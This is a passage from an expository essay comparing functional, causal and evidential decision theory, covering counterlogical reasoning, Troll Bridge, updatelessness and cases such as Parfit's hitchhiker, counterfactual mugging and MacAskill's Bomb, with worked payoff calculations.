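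In a third game, each agent tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents beat causal ones here too, but largely because Topper programmed the causal agents to ignore each other when estimating the average. With equal numbers of FDT, causal and random guessers, the causal agents guessed 23.68, while the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. Topper acknowledges that the causal agents were rather shallow. One guess among 10,000 barely changes the average, so if the causal agents had accurate beliefs about everyone else, they and the FDT agents would all guess 20.

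Topper hopes that such contests can settle the philosophical debate by experiment. They show that FDT's disposition can spread even if others detect it only moderately well. But a causal theorist who separates acts from dispositions already accepts that a disposition to one-box or cooperate can benefit the agent who has it. The contests also had no evidential agents, which would probably cooperate with each other on the same signals, so FDT's success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not evidence that it is better than EDT.

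Topper also left out Schwarz's causal agents who care about others. With these payoffs, a causal agent that valued every opponent's score as much as its own would always cooperate, just like the unconditional cooperators, who did worst. To compete with the FDT agents, it would have to care only about opponents who seemed likely to cooperate in return.

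## What it means for a fixed computation to have a different output

To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent whose decision function returns "one box" has to suppose that it returns "two boxes". A fixed function can't return anything else, so any conditional about what would follow is a counterlogical, and the agent needs a theory of counterlogicals. Unless the problem's description specifies which other events, such as a prediction or a twin's choice, depend on the same computation, the agent also needs a test for when two processes carry out the same computation.

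### Why ordinary conditionals don't help

Philosophers usually explain "if A were true, C would be true" in terms of possible worlds. The conditional is true if C is true in all the worlds where A is true that differ least from the actual world. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds for C to be false in, so the conditional counts as true whatever C is. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably could not have been fish. On the standard account, it is true that if whales were fish they would behave differently, and also true that they would behave exactly as they do now.

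Treating every conditional with an impossible antecedent as true would ruin an FDT agent's calculations. Suppose Emmy knows that her function returns "one box". Then "If it returned 'two boxes', I would get $1,000" and "If it returned 'two boxes', I would get $1,001,000" are both true. If she weights each payoff by her credence in the matching conditional, as Gibbard and Harper do, both weights are 1. She therefore values two-boxing at $1,002,000, which is more than the boxes can hold.

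Some counterlogicals seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* mentions the open question of whether P equals NP, which roughly asks whever every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. If P equalled NP, much of the internet's encryption would fail. That would still seem right after somebody proved that P doesn't equal NP. But in formal logic everything follows from a contradiction, so it would also follow that the encryption wouldn't fail.

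MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that looking for the closest impossible world would help. He imagines that the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have radically different laws of nature, because those laws rest on mathematics. Such a world would contain no atoms and nothing of value, so considering it doesn't help an agent decide how many boxes to take.

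### Supposing a different algorithm

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents never need to suppose anything impossible, because "my decision algorithm" has two readings. On the *de re* reading, it refers to a particular function, which could not have returned a different answer. On the *de dicto* reading, it means "my algorithm, whatever it is", which could have referred to a different function. Similarly, the number of planets could have been seven, although eight, the actual number, could not have been seven. On the de dicto reading, Emmy can suppose without contradiction that her algorithm returns "two boxes". Kocurek thinks this is enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the smoking lesion and staying in Damascus.

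The difficulty returns if the agent is certain it would still be running the same function even if its algorithm had given a different answer. Kocurek calls this condition *Counterfactual Robustness*. People rarely meet it because they don't know what their algorithm is, although someone might find out after years of therapy or brain scans. A program that can read its own source code may well meet it, and FDT's developers had such programs in mind.

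The de dicto reading also seems less helpful in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. If Emmy supposes that she is running some other program, that supposition doesn't change the program in the other room. She must also assume that the two programs would still match, which is the kind of link FDT is meant to explain.

Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for agents that know their own function, and describes three approaches. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by similarity to the actual world. Others put mathematical facts into a causal graph as variables, much as FDT does. On Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak's account, anyone who supposes something impossible is temporarily reinterpreting the words. To test a counterlogical, the agent considers interpretations that make the "if" part true and checks whether the "then" part is also true under them.

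This also answers Schwarz's worry about probability. If an agent supposes that A is both true and not true, then A and "not A" each have a probability of 1, but the rules of probability require the two to add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent and the theorist may mean different things by "not". Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept "A or not A" for every A, so they may give it a probability below 1. A theorist who describes their beliefs can still use the ordinary "not", and the probabilities of A and "not A" in that sense add up to 1.

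These accounts allow some counterlogicals to be false, but they don't determine which. Emmy could reinterpret her program as returning "two boxes" and either let the predictor's forecast change too or leave it alone. FDT needs the first interpretation. Kocurek acknowledges that only some interpretations are reasonable, that which ones are reasonable depends on context, and that in a sense the problem remains. He also suggests that artificial agents could learn which rankings or graphs earn them the most in typical situations. But people who disagree about Newcomb's problem also disagree about how to measure what an agent's choice earns.

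In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) proposes a way to avoid impossible suppositions. If the agent's knowledge leaves only one act possible, it forgets facts about itself until other acts are possible too, and then compares them. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Every value of p is consistent with what it still knows, and p = 0 pays the most. If there is a predictor, the agent considers a similar function that returns the other answer and substitutes it in every process that depends on the original. Leong doesn't specify what makes two functions similar, so the agent still needs to know what to forget and what to keep.

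### A graph and a proof search

Soares and Fallenstein tried two ways of working out what would follow from a different output. The first uses a graph with a variable for each algorithm, like the one FDT uses. To draw it, the agent has to recognise its own algorithm among the physical processes around it, even when a copy is written in another programming language or has scrambled code.

Finding exact copies would not be enough. In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With the right graph, the agent would calculate

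Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

and cooperate. An agent that looked only for exact copies of itself would miss the connection. It also needs a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects the others. This is clear enough for an opponent defined as matching the agent 80% of the time. It is much less clear for an opponent who relies on an imperfect model of the agent, or whose algorithm correlates with the agent's without referring to it.

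Soares and Fallenstein's other attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The environment is a program E that contains the agent A. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if A() = a, then E() = o", starting with the best outcome, and performs the first act for which it finds one. Nobody has to locate the agent or its copies, because a proof about the whole environment covers every place where the agent's output matters. Against an identical twin, the agent finds no proof that either act brings a payoff of 3, then finds a proof that cooperating brings 2, so it cooperates.

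This method requires an oracle for provability. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they wanted to define the best act, not to write a practical program. The method also requires the outcomes to be provable, and they may not be if the environment is random or if other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

The search can also give wrong results for other programs. Suppose returning High, Med or Low gives a payoff of 3, 2 or 1, and someone uses the search to find the best act for a program that always returns Low. Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't return Med. Since a false statement implies anything, arithmetic also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the search tests Med before High, it picks Med.

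Benson-Tilsen showed that this doesn't happen when the search analyses the agent running it, because testing the best outcome first amounts to playing chicken. But Soares and Fallenstein were troubled by the failure with other programs, and doubted that logical implication is the right way to understand counterlogicals. A version that maximised expected utility would also run into the 0/0 problem.

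### A market in unproved sentences

An agent can condition on an act if it isn't yet certain what it will do, so it would benefit from reasonable probabilities for mathematical facts that nobody has worked out. *Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, produces such probabilities with a simulated market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. A share in "the ten-billionth digit of pi is 7" might cost $0.10 until somebody calculates the digit.

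The traders in this market are computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices, while a separate process keeps proving theorems. Each day, the market sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices failed to reflect a simple pattern in mathematics, a trader could keep making money from it. The prices therefore come to reflect such patterns, often long before each case is proved.

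An agent could use these prices to evaluate its acts:

P(outcome | act) = price of "act and outcome" / price of "act"

But this ratio can be badly wrong if the act is very unlikely. Suppose traders are almost sure Emmy will take the $5 bill today. A share in "Emmy takes the $10" costs $0.001, and a share in "Emmy takes the $10 and gets $10" costs $0.0002. The ratio implies only a 0.2 chance that she gets $10 if she takes the $10 bill, so the bill seems to be worth $2 and she takes the $5. Both sentences are now false, so both shares are worthless. A trader who correctly thought the second share was too cheap would have lost money by buying it.

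If it is easy to prove what the $10 bill pays, a trader can still profit by buying the second share and selling the first, which pushes their prices together. But if the proof requires a long calculation, the mistake may last because Emmy's choice keeps the market from testing it. Forced exploration would correct it by making her take the $10 occasionally.

### The troll under the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem for agents that already use such safeguards, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, which the agent reasons with, is inconsistent.

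| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The agent searches for proofs about each act's payoff and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. This method avoids the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. If arithmetic is consistent, as most people believe, the bridge is safe. But the agent can reason as follows.

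1. Suppose that arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent's program crosses only if there is a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
4. That proof and the one in step 1 give different payoffs for crossing, so together they prove that the agent doesn't cross.
5. But arithmetic can also check that there is a proof on which the agent's program crosses, so it proves that the agent does cross. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
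6. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
7. So if arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10.
8. The agent finds this proof, and also a proof that staying pays 0, so it stays.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the same kind of argument without the troll. The problem was originally an objection to using proof length to decide what would follow from an act.

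Demski doesn't think the agent is wrong to stay off the bridge, because it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would explode does seem wrong. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In a second version, the agent does make the wrong choice. It now uses probabilities and picks the act with the higher expected utility, but it follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of this, one would expect it to value crossing at

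0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8

The agent instead finds another argument of the same kind. Suppose it is provable that crossing has utility −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable without the supposition that crossing has utility −10. The agent stays, and would do so even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

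Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore. Demski claims that an exploring agent that uses logical induction eventually fails too. It may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then discover the proof and stop. He doesn't give a proof of this claim, so it is less well supported than the other results. An agent that learns from rewards without logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out expecting to succeed.

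### Whether the agent is right to stay

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistent logic takes the place of the lesion, since it would cause both the agent to cross and the troll to blow up the bridge. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of inconsistent logic. In effect, it treats its own act as a new observation and infers what else must be true, as an evidential agent does.

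He compares this to a chess player who sees that endangering her queen would force checkmate in four moves. She rejects the move because she reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves. But she ought to work out where the move leads before deciding what kind of player would make it.

Several commenters defended the agent. As one summarised it, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent concludes that the bridge will blow up. Anyone who knew the agent's program and saw it start to cross could draw the same conclusion. Another commenter agreed that an observer should reason this way but argued that the agent should not while deciding whether to cross.

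Demski conceded that an agent can reasonably expect to make more mistakes after doing something that looks foolish, and that the proof-based agent might be a case of this. He still thought the probabilistic agent was reasoning in a circle, because it has no separate reason to think that crossing is foolish. It concludes that crossing would turn out badly only because it would refuse to cross if it believed that.

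The commenters are right that the argument is valid, but that doesn't make it a good basis for the choice. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent could cross safely, and only its acceptance of the argument stops it. This is a more serious problem for EDT than the original smoking lesion, because the evidence comes from the agent's own reasoning rather than from statistics about other people.

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, proposes a way for the agent to cross. He argues that a bettor can guarantee a profit against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, so the two should agree, but the agent shouldn't calculate the former from the latter. Suppose the agent has learned to expect 10 from crossing and would keep this counterfactual expectation even if it found a proof that crossing yields −10. Then, even if such a proof existed,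 the agent could cross because it expected a good result. It no longer follows that the troll would blow up the bridge, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the agent never finds the proof. Its conditional expectation therefore also stays at 10.

In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, a reader objected that this agent must be willing to ignore a proof about its own payoff. Demski agreed and argued that any agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will fail to cross. His proposal is promising because the two kinds of expectation disagree only in a case that never arises. But he has not constructed a theory that guarantees this, and he relies on experience to supply the counterfactual expectations.

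### Causes among logical facts

Demski gives up the idea that there is one correct procedure for evaluating counterlogicals. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post whose author is unsure whether to prefer FDT or EDT, instead tries to define the arrows in FDT's graph using *conditional independence*, which researchers also use to infer ordinary causes from correlations. In the barometer example, storms are more likely when the reading is low, but among days with the same air pressure, the chance of a storm doesn't depend on the reading. This fits a graph in which air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

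The same test can apply to logical facts, such as the product that Yudkowsky's calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune are about to display. The two displays are correlated for someone who doesn't know the product. Once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one display by seeing the other. This fits Yudkowsky's graph, in which the product is a common cause of both displays.

More than one graph can produce the same pattern. The barometer data would also fit a chain in which the mercury affects the pressure and the pressure affects the storm. *Operationalizing FDT* answers that real causal graphs contain so many variables that some other relation will probably rule out the wrong arrow. That seems reasonable for the weather, but it is less obvious that a graph of a few logical facts about one decision would contain enough variables.

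The agent also has to forget some of what it knows. A fact with probability 1 doesn't correlate with anything, so someone who already knows the product can't use correlations to discover that the displays depend on it. An agent that uses logical induction could return to an earlier state of belief by using the market's prices from a day before it knew the answer.

The post also suggests a test that works for known facts. Let K(A) be the length of the shortest proof of A. Two facts are related if it takes less to prove them together than to prove them separately:

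K(A and B) < K(A) + K(B)

Since people are often confident of things they can't prove, the post would replace proofs with less formal arguments. One commenter pointed out that the test seems to detect only facts that support each other, since a proof of one never makes the other harder to prove. But facts can also be evidence against each other, and a decision theory needs to represent both kinds of connection.

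Once the agent has a graph, it sets its output, cuts the arrows leading into that output and works out what follows. The post also has the agent forget certain observations, which matters if it has already seen the result of a prediction. To show why one might want logical causes, the post describes a version of XOR blackmail that uses a proof instead of a letter. Early in life, before it has heard of committing to policies, an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does not cause the agent to survive, even logically.

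An evidential agent burns the $10, because doing so is a sign that it will live. An agent that cuts the arrows keeps the $10, because burning the money would not change whether it dies. In the termite case, an evidential homeowner could have committed to refusing before the predictor investigated, but this agent had no such opportunity. One could argue that it should act as it would have wanted to before finding the proof, but the post presents logical causation as another possible reason not to burn the money, and perhaps the true one.

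The post also considers rejecting the example, because it is hard to see how the agent could find such a proof. The obvious way is to prove each half separately, for instance that the agent will keep the $10 and that it will die soon, but then the agent would already know what it was going to do. A proof that settled neither half would presumably rely on a connection between burning money and dying, and burning the money might then be more than a sign of whether the agent will die soon. Until someone describes how the agent could find the proof, the case is weak support for FDT over EDT.

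### Two calculators with opposite signs

A graph also needs to show which physical processes depend on the same computation. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two processes do. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If "−" means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign of the answer, so the two run different algorithms. If "−" marks positive numbers in the foreign country, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

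MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret the symbols. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation of Emmy, so she should take one box if people interpret the simulation as running her algorithm, and both boxes if they don't.

The calculators themselves pose little problem for FDT, because anyone who sees 7336 on the first display can predict −7336 on the second, whatever the minus sign means. FDT requires the predictor's forecast to vary with Emmy's output in some definite way, but the two don't have to use the same symbols. Dai's theory already allowed for programs with different code whose outputs are logically related.

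Most accounts of physical computation match a system's physical states to the steps of an algorithm, and one system can match many algorithms at once. In MacAskill's harder case, part of the US economy happens to match Emmy's algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm had a different output would then mean supposing a different economy too, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice. A defender of FDT has to rule out such accidental matches.

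Demski replied in the comments that these problems of indeterminacy affect other theories too. EDT, for example, runs into difficulty when an agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. He also said that FDT was partly vague by design because it was meant to cover a family of theories. The comparison with EDT is a fair answer to anyone who thinks EDT has no such trouble, but applying EDT doesn't require knowing whether two processes run the same algorithm. Defenders of FDT therefore still need to answer MacAskill's question.

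### From a statistical regularity to a prediction

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose some physical process S, like the lesion, makes people inclined to take one box and also determines whether the opaque box contains money. If S does this without any predictor, FDT treats the correlation as a mere statistical regularity and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose another agent uses S to predict who will take one box and puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT's defenders would presumably recommend taking one box.

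In intermediate cases, the second agent only partly understands what it is doing, or S itself gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation, which MacAskill finds implausible. He adds that most ways of predicting people, such as knowing whether they are Scottish or English, don't involve anything like running their algorithm. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

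One reply is that logical dependence comes in degrees, as it does for Soares and Fallenstein's 80% opponent. In Yudkowsky's calculation for an uncertain match, one-boxing would gradually become more attractive as S became more like a predictor, and the recommendation would change only where the two options are equally good. As a predictor becomes more accurate, EDT's advice changes in the same way. The abrupt change is therefore no worse than in other theories, if someone can say how to measure the degree of dependence.

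Shared information is one possible measure. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes it for logical facts, not as an answer to MacAskill, but it could extend to algorithms. Two algorithms share information if a description of both together is shorter than two separate descriptions combined. The calculators with opposite signs would share almost all their information, because adding an instruction to reverse the sign turns a description of one into a description of the other. But two agents could also share a lot of information that doesn't affect their choices, such as facts about geography, so the measure would have to count only the information that does.

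Some defenders of FDT say that a prediction depends on an agent if it uses correlations that would survive a change in the agent's source code, which avoids the need to compare algorithms. Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A designer who made an agent take both boxes would not change the prediction, so the agent should take both.

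Suppose instead that the predictor has watched the agent play 100 times and expects one-boxing if the agent chose one box in more than half of those games. The predictor has never seen the program, but the program produced all the earlier choices. If the designer had written it to take both boxes, the predictor would expect two-boxing. The program should therefore usually take one box. Over many games it could do even better by taking one box slightly more than half the time, which would keep the opaque box full and earn it an average of almost $1,000,500.

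This test also removes the abrupt change MacAskill describes. The right choice depends only on whether changing the agent's program would change the money, so putting a second agent between them makes no difference by itself. If S is a gene and the second agent looks only at the gene, rewriting the program would not change the money, and the agent should take both boxes with or without the second agent. If the money depends on what the program would do, the agent should take one box in either case. FDT would still recommend taking both boxes when a predictor uses only nationality, but its defenders could accept that.

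However, the test relies on a designer outside the problem who chooses the agent's program, and no agent can choose its own program while it is deciding. The test also gives no clear answer in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because Emmy should defect if the designer rewrites only the copy in her room but cooperate if the designer rewrites the source code that both players share.

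## Whether to set aside what one has already observed

FDT combines logical dependence with a separate idea, *updatelessness*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even if another act looks better now.

### Two boxes with nothing hidden

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor, who is 99% accurate, expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and is empty otherwise. Suppose the agent sees the million.

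Causal and evidential agents both take the extra $1,000, since they can already see what the boxes contain. But agents that would do this rarely see the million. MacDermott and colleagues compare the average winnings of an agent that always takes both boxes with those of an agent committed to taking one box if it sees the million:

Always two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One box on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

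An updateless agent compares these policies and takes one box, even if it counts only what its policy causes.

Being updateless makes no difference in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither player observes anything before choosing. An updateless causal agent therefore defects against its twin, even though it takes only one box in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An updating evidential agent cooperates with its twin but takes both transparent boxes.

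The predictor's rule needs careful wording. If she filled the box whenever she expected the agent to take one box, without specifying what it would see, an agent that takes one box only when the million is missing would prove her wrong every time, so she couldn't be 99% accurate. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having her predict the response to one particular observation, which is a fact about the agent's policy. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor who reveals her predictions can steer an agent by choosing which one to reveal, as long as the agent would act as predicted. But how the agent responds to each prediction determines which ones she can truthfully reveal.

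### A ride out of the desert

*Parfit's hitchhiker* has the same structure but a more familiar kind of predictor. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. To her, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so both causal and evidential agents refuse. If they know this about themselves, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. The expected results are

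Disposed to pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Disposed to refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff in Parfit's hitchhiker turns it into the transparent Newcomb problem. Paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000, and dying corresponds to finding an empty box and taking the $1,000.

Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the descriptions cause the difference, since the first draws attention to a death and the second to money on the table. They also note that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. This weakens the driver example as an argument for being updateless. An agent who cares about keeping her word will pay even if she updates on being in the city, so the example tests decision theories only if she cares only about her money and survival.

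### Paying for a coin that landed the wrong way

Unlike the hitchhiker, who pays after getting a ride, the agent in Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* receives nothing for paying. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, she asks the agent for, say, $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000 only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns that the coin landed tails.

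Paying now loses $100 and can't change the coin, so causal and evidential agents refuse. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing had one of $0. An updateless agent chooses the policy that was best before the toss, so it pays.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent problem that needs no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating his true credence. He can't see Alice's face from the other room, but he is good at working out how she reasons. They play only once, and Alice's card is low.

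If Alice shows a low card, Bob states a probability of 0 that it is high, and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob knows that any card she hides is high, and she loses $1 whenever she hides one. If she always hides her card, Bob states a probability of one half.

| | Low card | High card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice reveals a low card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Alice always conceals | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

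Hiding the low card costs Alice 25¢ and saves her 75¢ only in a case she now knows didn't happen. An updateless Alice hides it anyway, while an updating Alice shows it, so she can never keep a high card secret from someone who understands her.

### The updateless rule

An updateless agent can still act on its observations. MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that she prefers hummus, should choose hummus, whatever her earlier probabilities favoured. Demski replies in the comments that the updateless rule also leads her to choose hummus, because it evaluates policies, and "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" beats "always choose avocado" even by her earlier probabilities.

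When each observation has a fixed probability, the value of a policy is a sum over the possible observations:

V(policy) = Σ P(observation) × E[utility | observation, the act the policy assigns to it]

If the act chosen for each observation affects only that observation's term in the expected utility, the best policy assigns each observation the act that looks best after updating on it. Otherwise, the two approaches can differ. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the policy changes the probability of seeing the million. In the card game, what Alice does with a low card changes what she loses with a high one.

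MacDermott and colleagues note that choosing a policy instead of an act is not enough to make an agent updateless. An agent that has seen the million and then compares policies while taking its presence as given still takes both boxes.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* defines the updateless version of any theory as the result of using that theory to choose a policy as soon as the agent comes into existence. Under this definition, timing still matters to a causal agent, because if the predictor had finished her work before the agent existed, the agent's policy could not affect the prediction and the agent would take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the decision rule itself as a cause of the prediction.

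### The case from precommitment

Causal and evidential agents can both see in advance that they will do badly in these problems. If it could, either would commit beforehand to taking one transparent box or paying the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if making such a commitment is rational, so is acting predictably as though one had made it. An agent that does so gets the same results without having to foresee the problem or pay for a way to commit itself.

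They add that a rational agent should never expect information to harm it, because it can always ignore what it learns. Yet an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the boxes. They also think that a correct theory of choice should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that an agent stop following CDT in future problems of this kind.

Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent can want to bind its later self. Others say the two sides are answering different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best act.

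In *Coherent Care*, Demski rejects this compromise. He argues that a single agent consists of many decisions that serve a shared purpose, so good advice should not set them against each other. He also imagines a designer putting different decision procedures into a decision problem, and judges each procedure by its average result over the whole problem. By that standard, an agent should take only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem and pay in counterfactual mugging.

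Alice's choice to reveal a low card looks like the kind of conflict Demski has in mind. A policy fails one test he considers if another policy would be better by the agent's preferences at some decision points and worse at none. Revealing passes this test if Alice, holding a low card, cares only about what she will actually lose, because hiding the card costs her 25¢. Demski allows that other tests may be better. But revealing would fail a test only on the assumption that Alice still cares about what she would have lost with a high card, and an updating theorist can deny that she should.

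### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill's Bomb case makes the consequences of that assumption much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor's chance of error was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

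Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns. To see why, suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing $1 trillion. The two policies for seeing a bomb then have these average losses:

Take Left: 10^(−24) × $10^12 = $10^(−12)

Take Right: about $100

The calculation doesn't depend on FDT's view of dependence. An updateless causal agent whose policy affected the simulation would also take Left.

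MacAskill thinks this breaks a basic rule he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If an agent is certain of her situation and of the result of each act, she should choose the act with the best result. He expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of what she sees, and answers that a similar rule would hold for near-certainty.

In the comments, Demski defended taking Left. He argued that a decision problem should specify a procedure for putting agents into it, and that one should judge a policy by its results across all the cases that procedure might produce. Of a trillion trillion agents with a policy of taking Left, about one will meet a bomb and the others will each save $100, so on this view MacAskill judges the policy by its rarest outcome.

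That reply explains why a designer would choose the policy, but not why the one unlucky agent should follow it. She knows she is the exception, and her death doesn't save anyone else $100. MacAskill isn't persuaded by judging her choice on how she would have done in possible worlds she isn't in. Schwarz similarly prefers to test theories by how well they do once a problem has arisen, however it arose, though he admits he can't prove this test is better.

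However, Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver in the hitchhiker case, where the agent knows she is safely in the city. Someone who would pay the driver but take Right needs a different objection to FDT. She might say that an agent should follow an advantageous policy when doing so means a moderate loss, but not when it means losing her life. The updateless rule has no such limit, because it weighs a loss only by how likely it seemed beforehand.

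### What the simulation sees

A later commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, so the prediction doesn't depend on how the real agent would respond to a bomb. Even an updateless agent would then take Right if she found a bomb in Left. FDT recommends taking Left and burning only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

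But in that version, an agent who sees a bomb may be the simulation. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* suggests that this kind of uncertainty would make causal and evidential agents act as though they were updateless. Neal's argument about simulations then applies. An agent who sees the million might be inside the predictor's model, where taking one box causes the real agent to find the money.

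One of FDT's defenders used a similar idea against Schwarz's example of a man who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The defender argued that if the man is disposed to refuse, the blackmailer will probably leave him alone, so the person considering the demand is probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's argument works best if the predictor runs a conscious simulation. A driver who reads faces doesn't need one, and neither does Bob when he reasons about Alice, so in these cases an agent must still choose between updating and being updateless.

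### Owing one's existence to a policy

Schwarz's *Procreation* case combines updatelessness with FDT's view of dependence. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he values even a miserable existence highly. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that the man would not exist.

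To use invented numbers, let a good life be worth 100, a miserable one 60 and never existing 0, and let the chance of not existing be one half. An FDT agent calculates

Have children: 60

Remain childless: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

An FDT agent has children and is miserable. A causal agent knows that it already exists, compares the value of having children (60) with that of remaining childless (100), and remains childless. An updateless causal agent does the same, since its policy can't affect its father. FDT recommends having children because it treats the father's choice as depending on the same computation as the agent's, and also sets aside the agent's knowledge that it exists.

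A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the case is impossible if every generation follows FDT and exists only because the previous one had children. Some ancestor must have come first, and since his own existence wasn't at stake, he would have avoided the misery and had no descendants. The commenter added that if the link between generations is imperfect, FDT still does better because it makes nonexistence less likely. Schwarz replied that he had never assumed a perfect link and saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

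Defenders of FDT could again say that Schwarz judges it by only one of the ways things might have gone. That reply is less convincing in Procreation than in Bomb, where the agents who never meet a bomb are real people who save $100. Everyone who faces the choice in Procreation exists, so to count nonexistence as a loss, the man has to evaluate the policy from before his own conception. He had no earlier self who could have made a commitment then, so the argument from precommitment doesn't support having children.

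### Four ways of supposing an output

An agent could try to forget only the observations that depend on its choice. *Operationalizing FDT* considers this using a logical graph of the hitchhiker case, in which an arrow runs from "my algorithm pays" to "I am in the city" because the driver's decision depends on whether the agent would pay.

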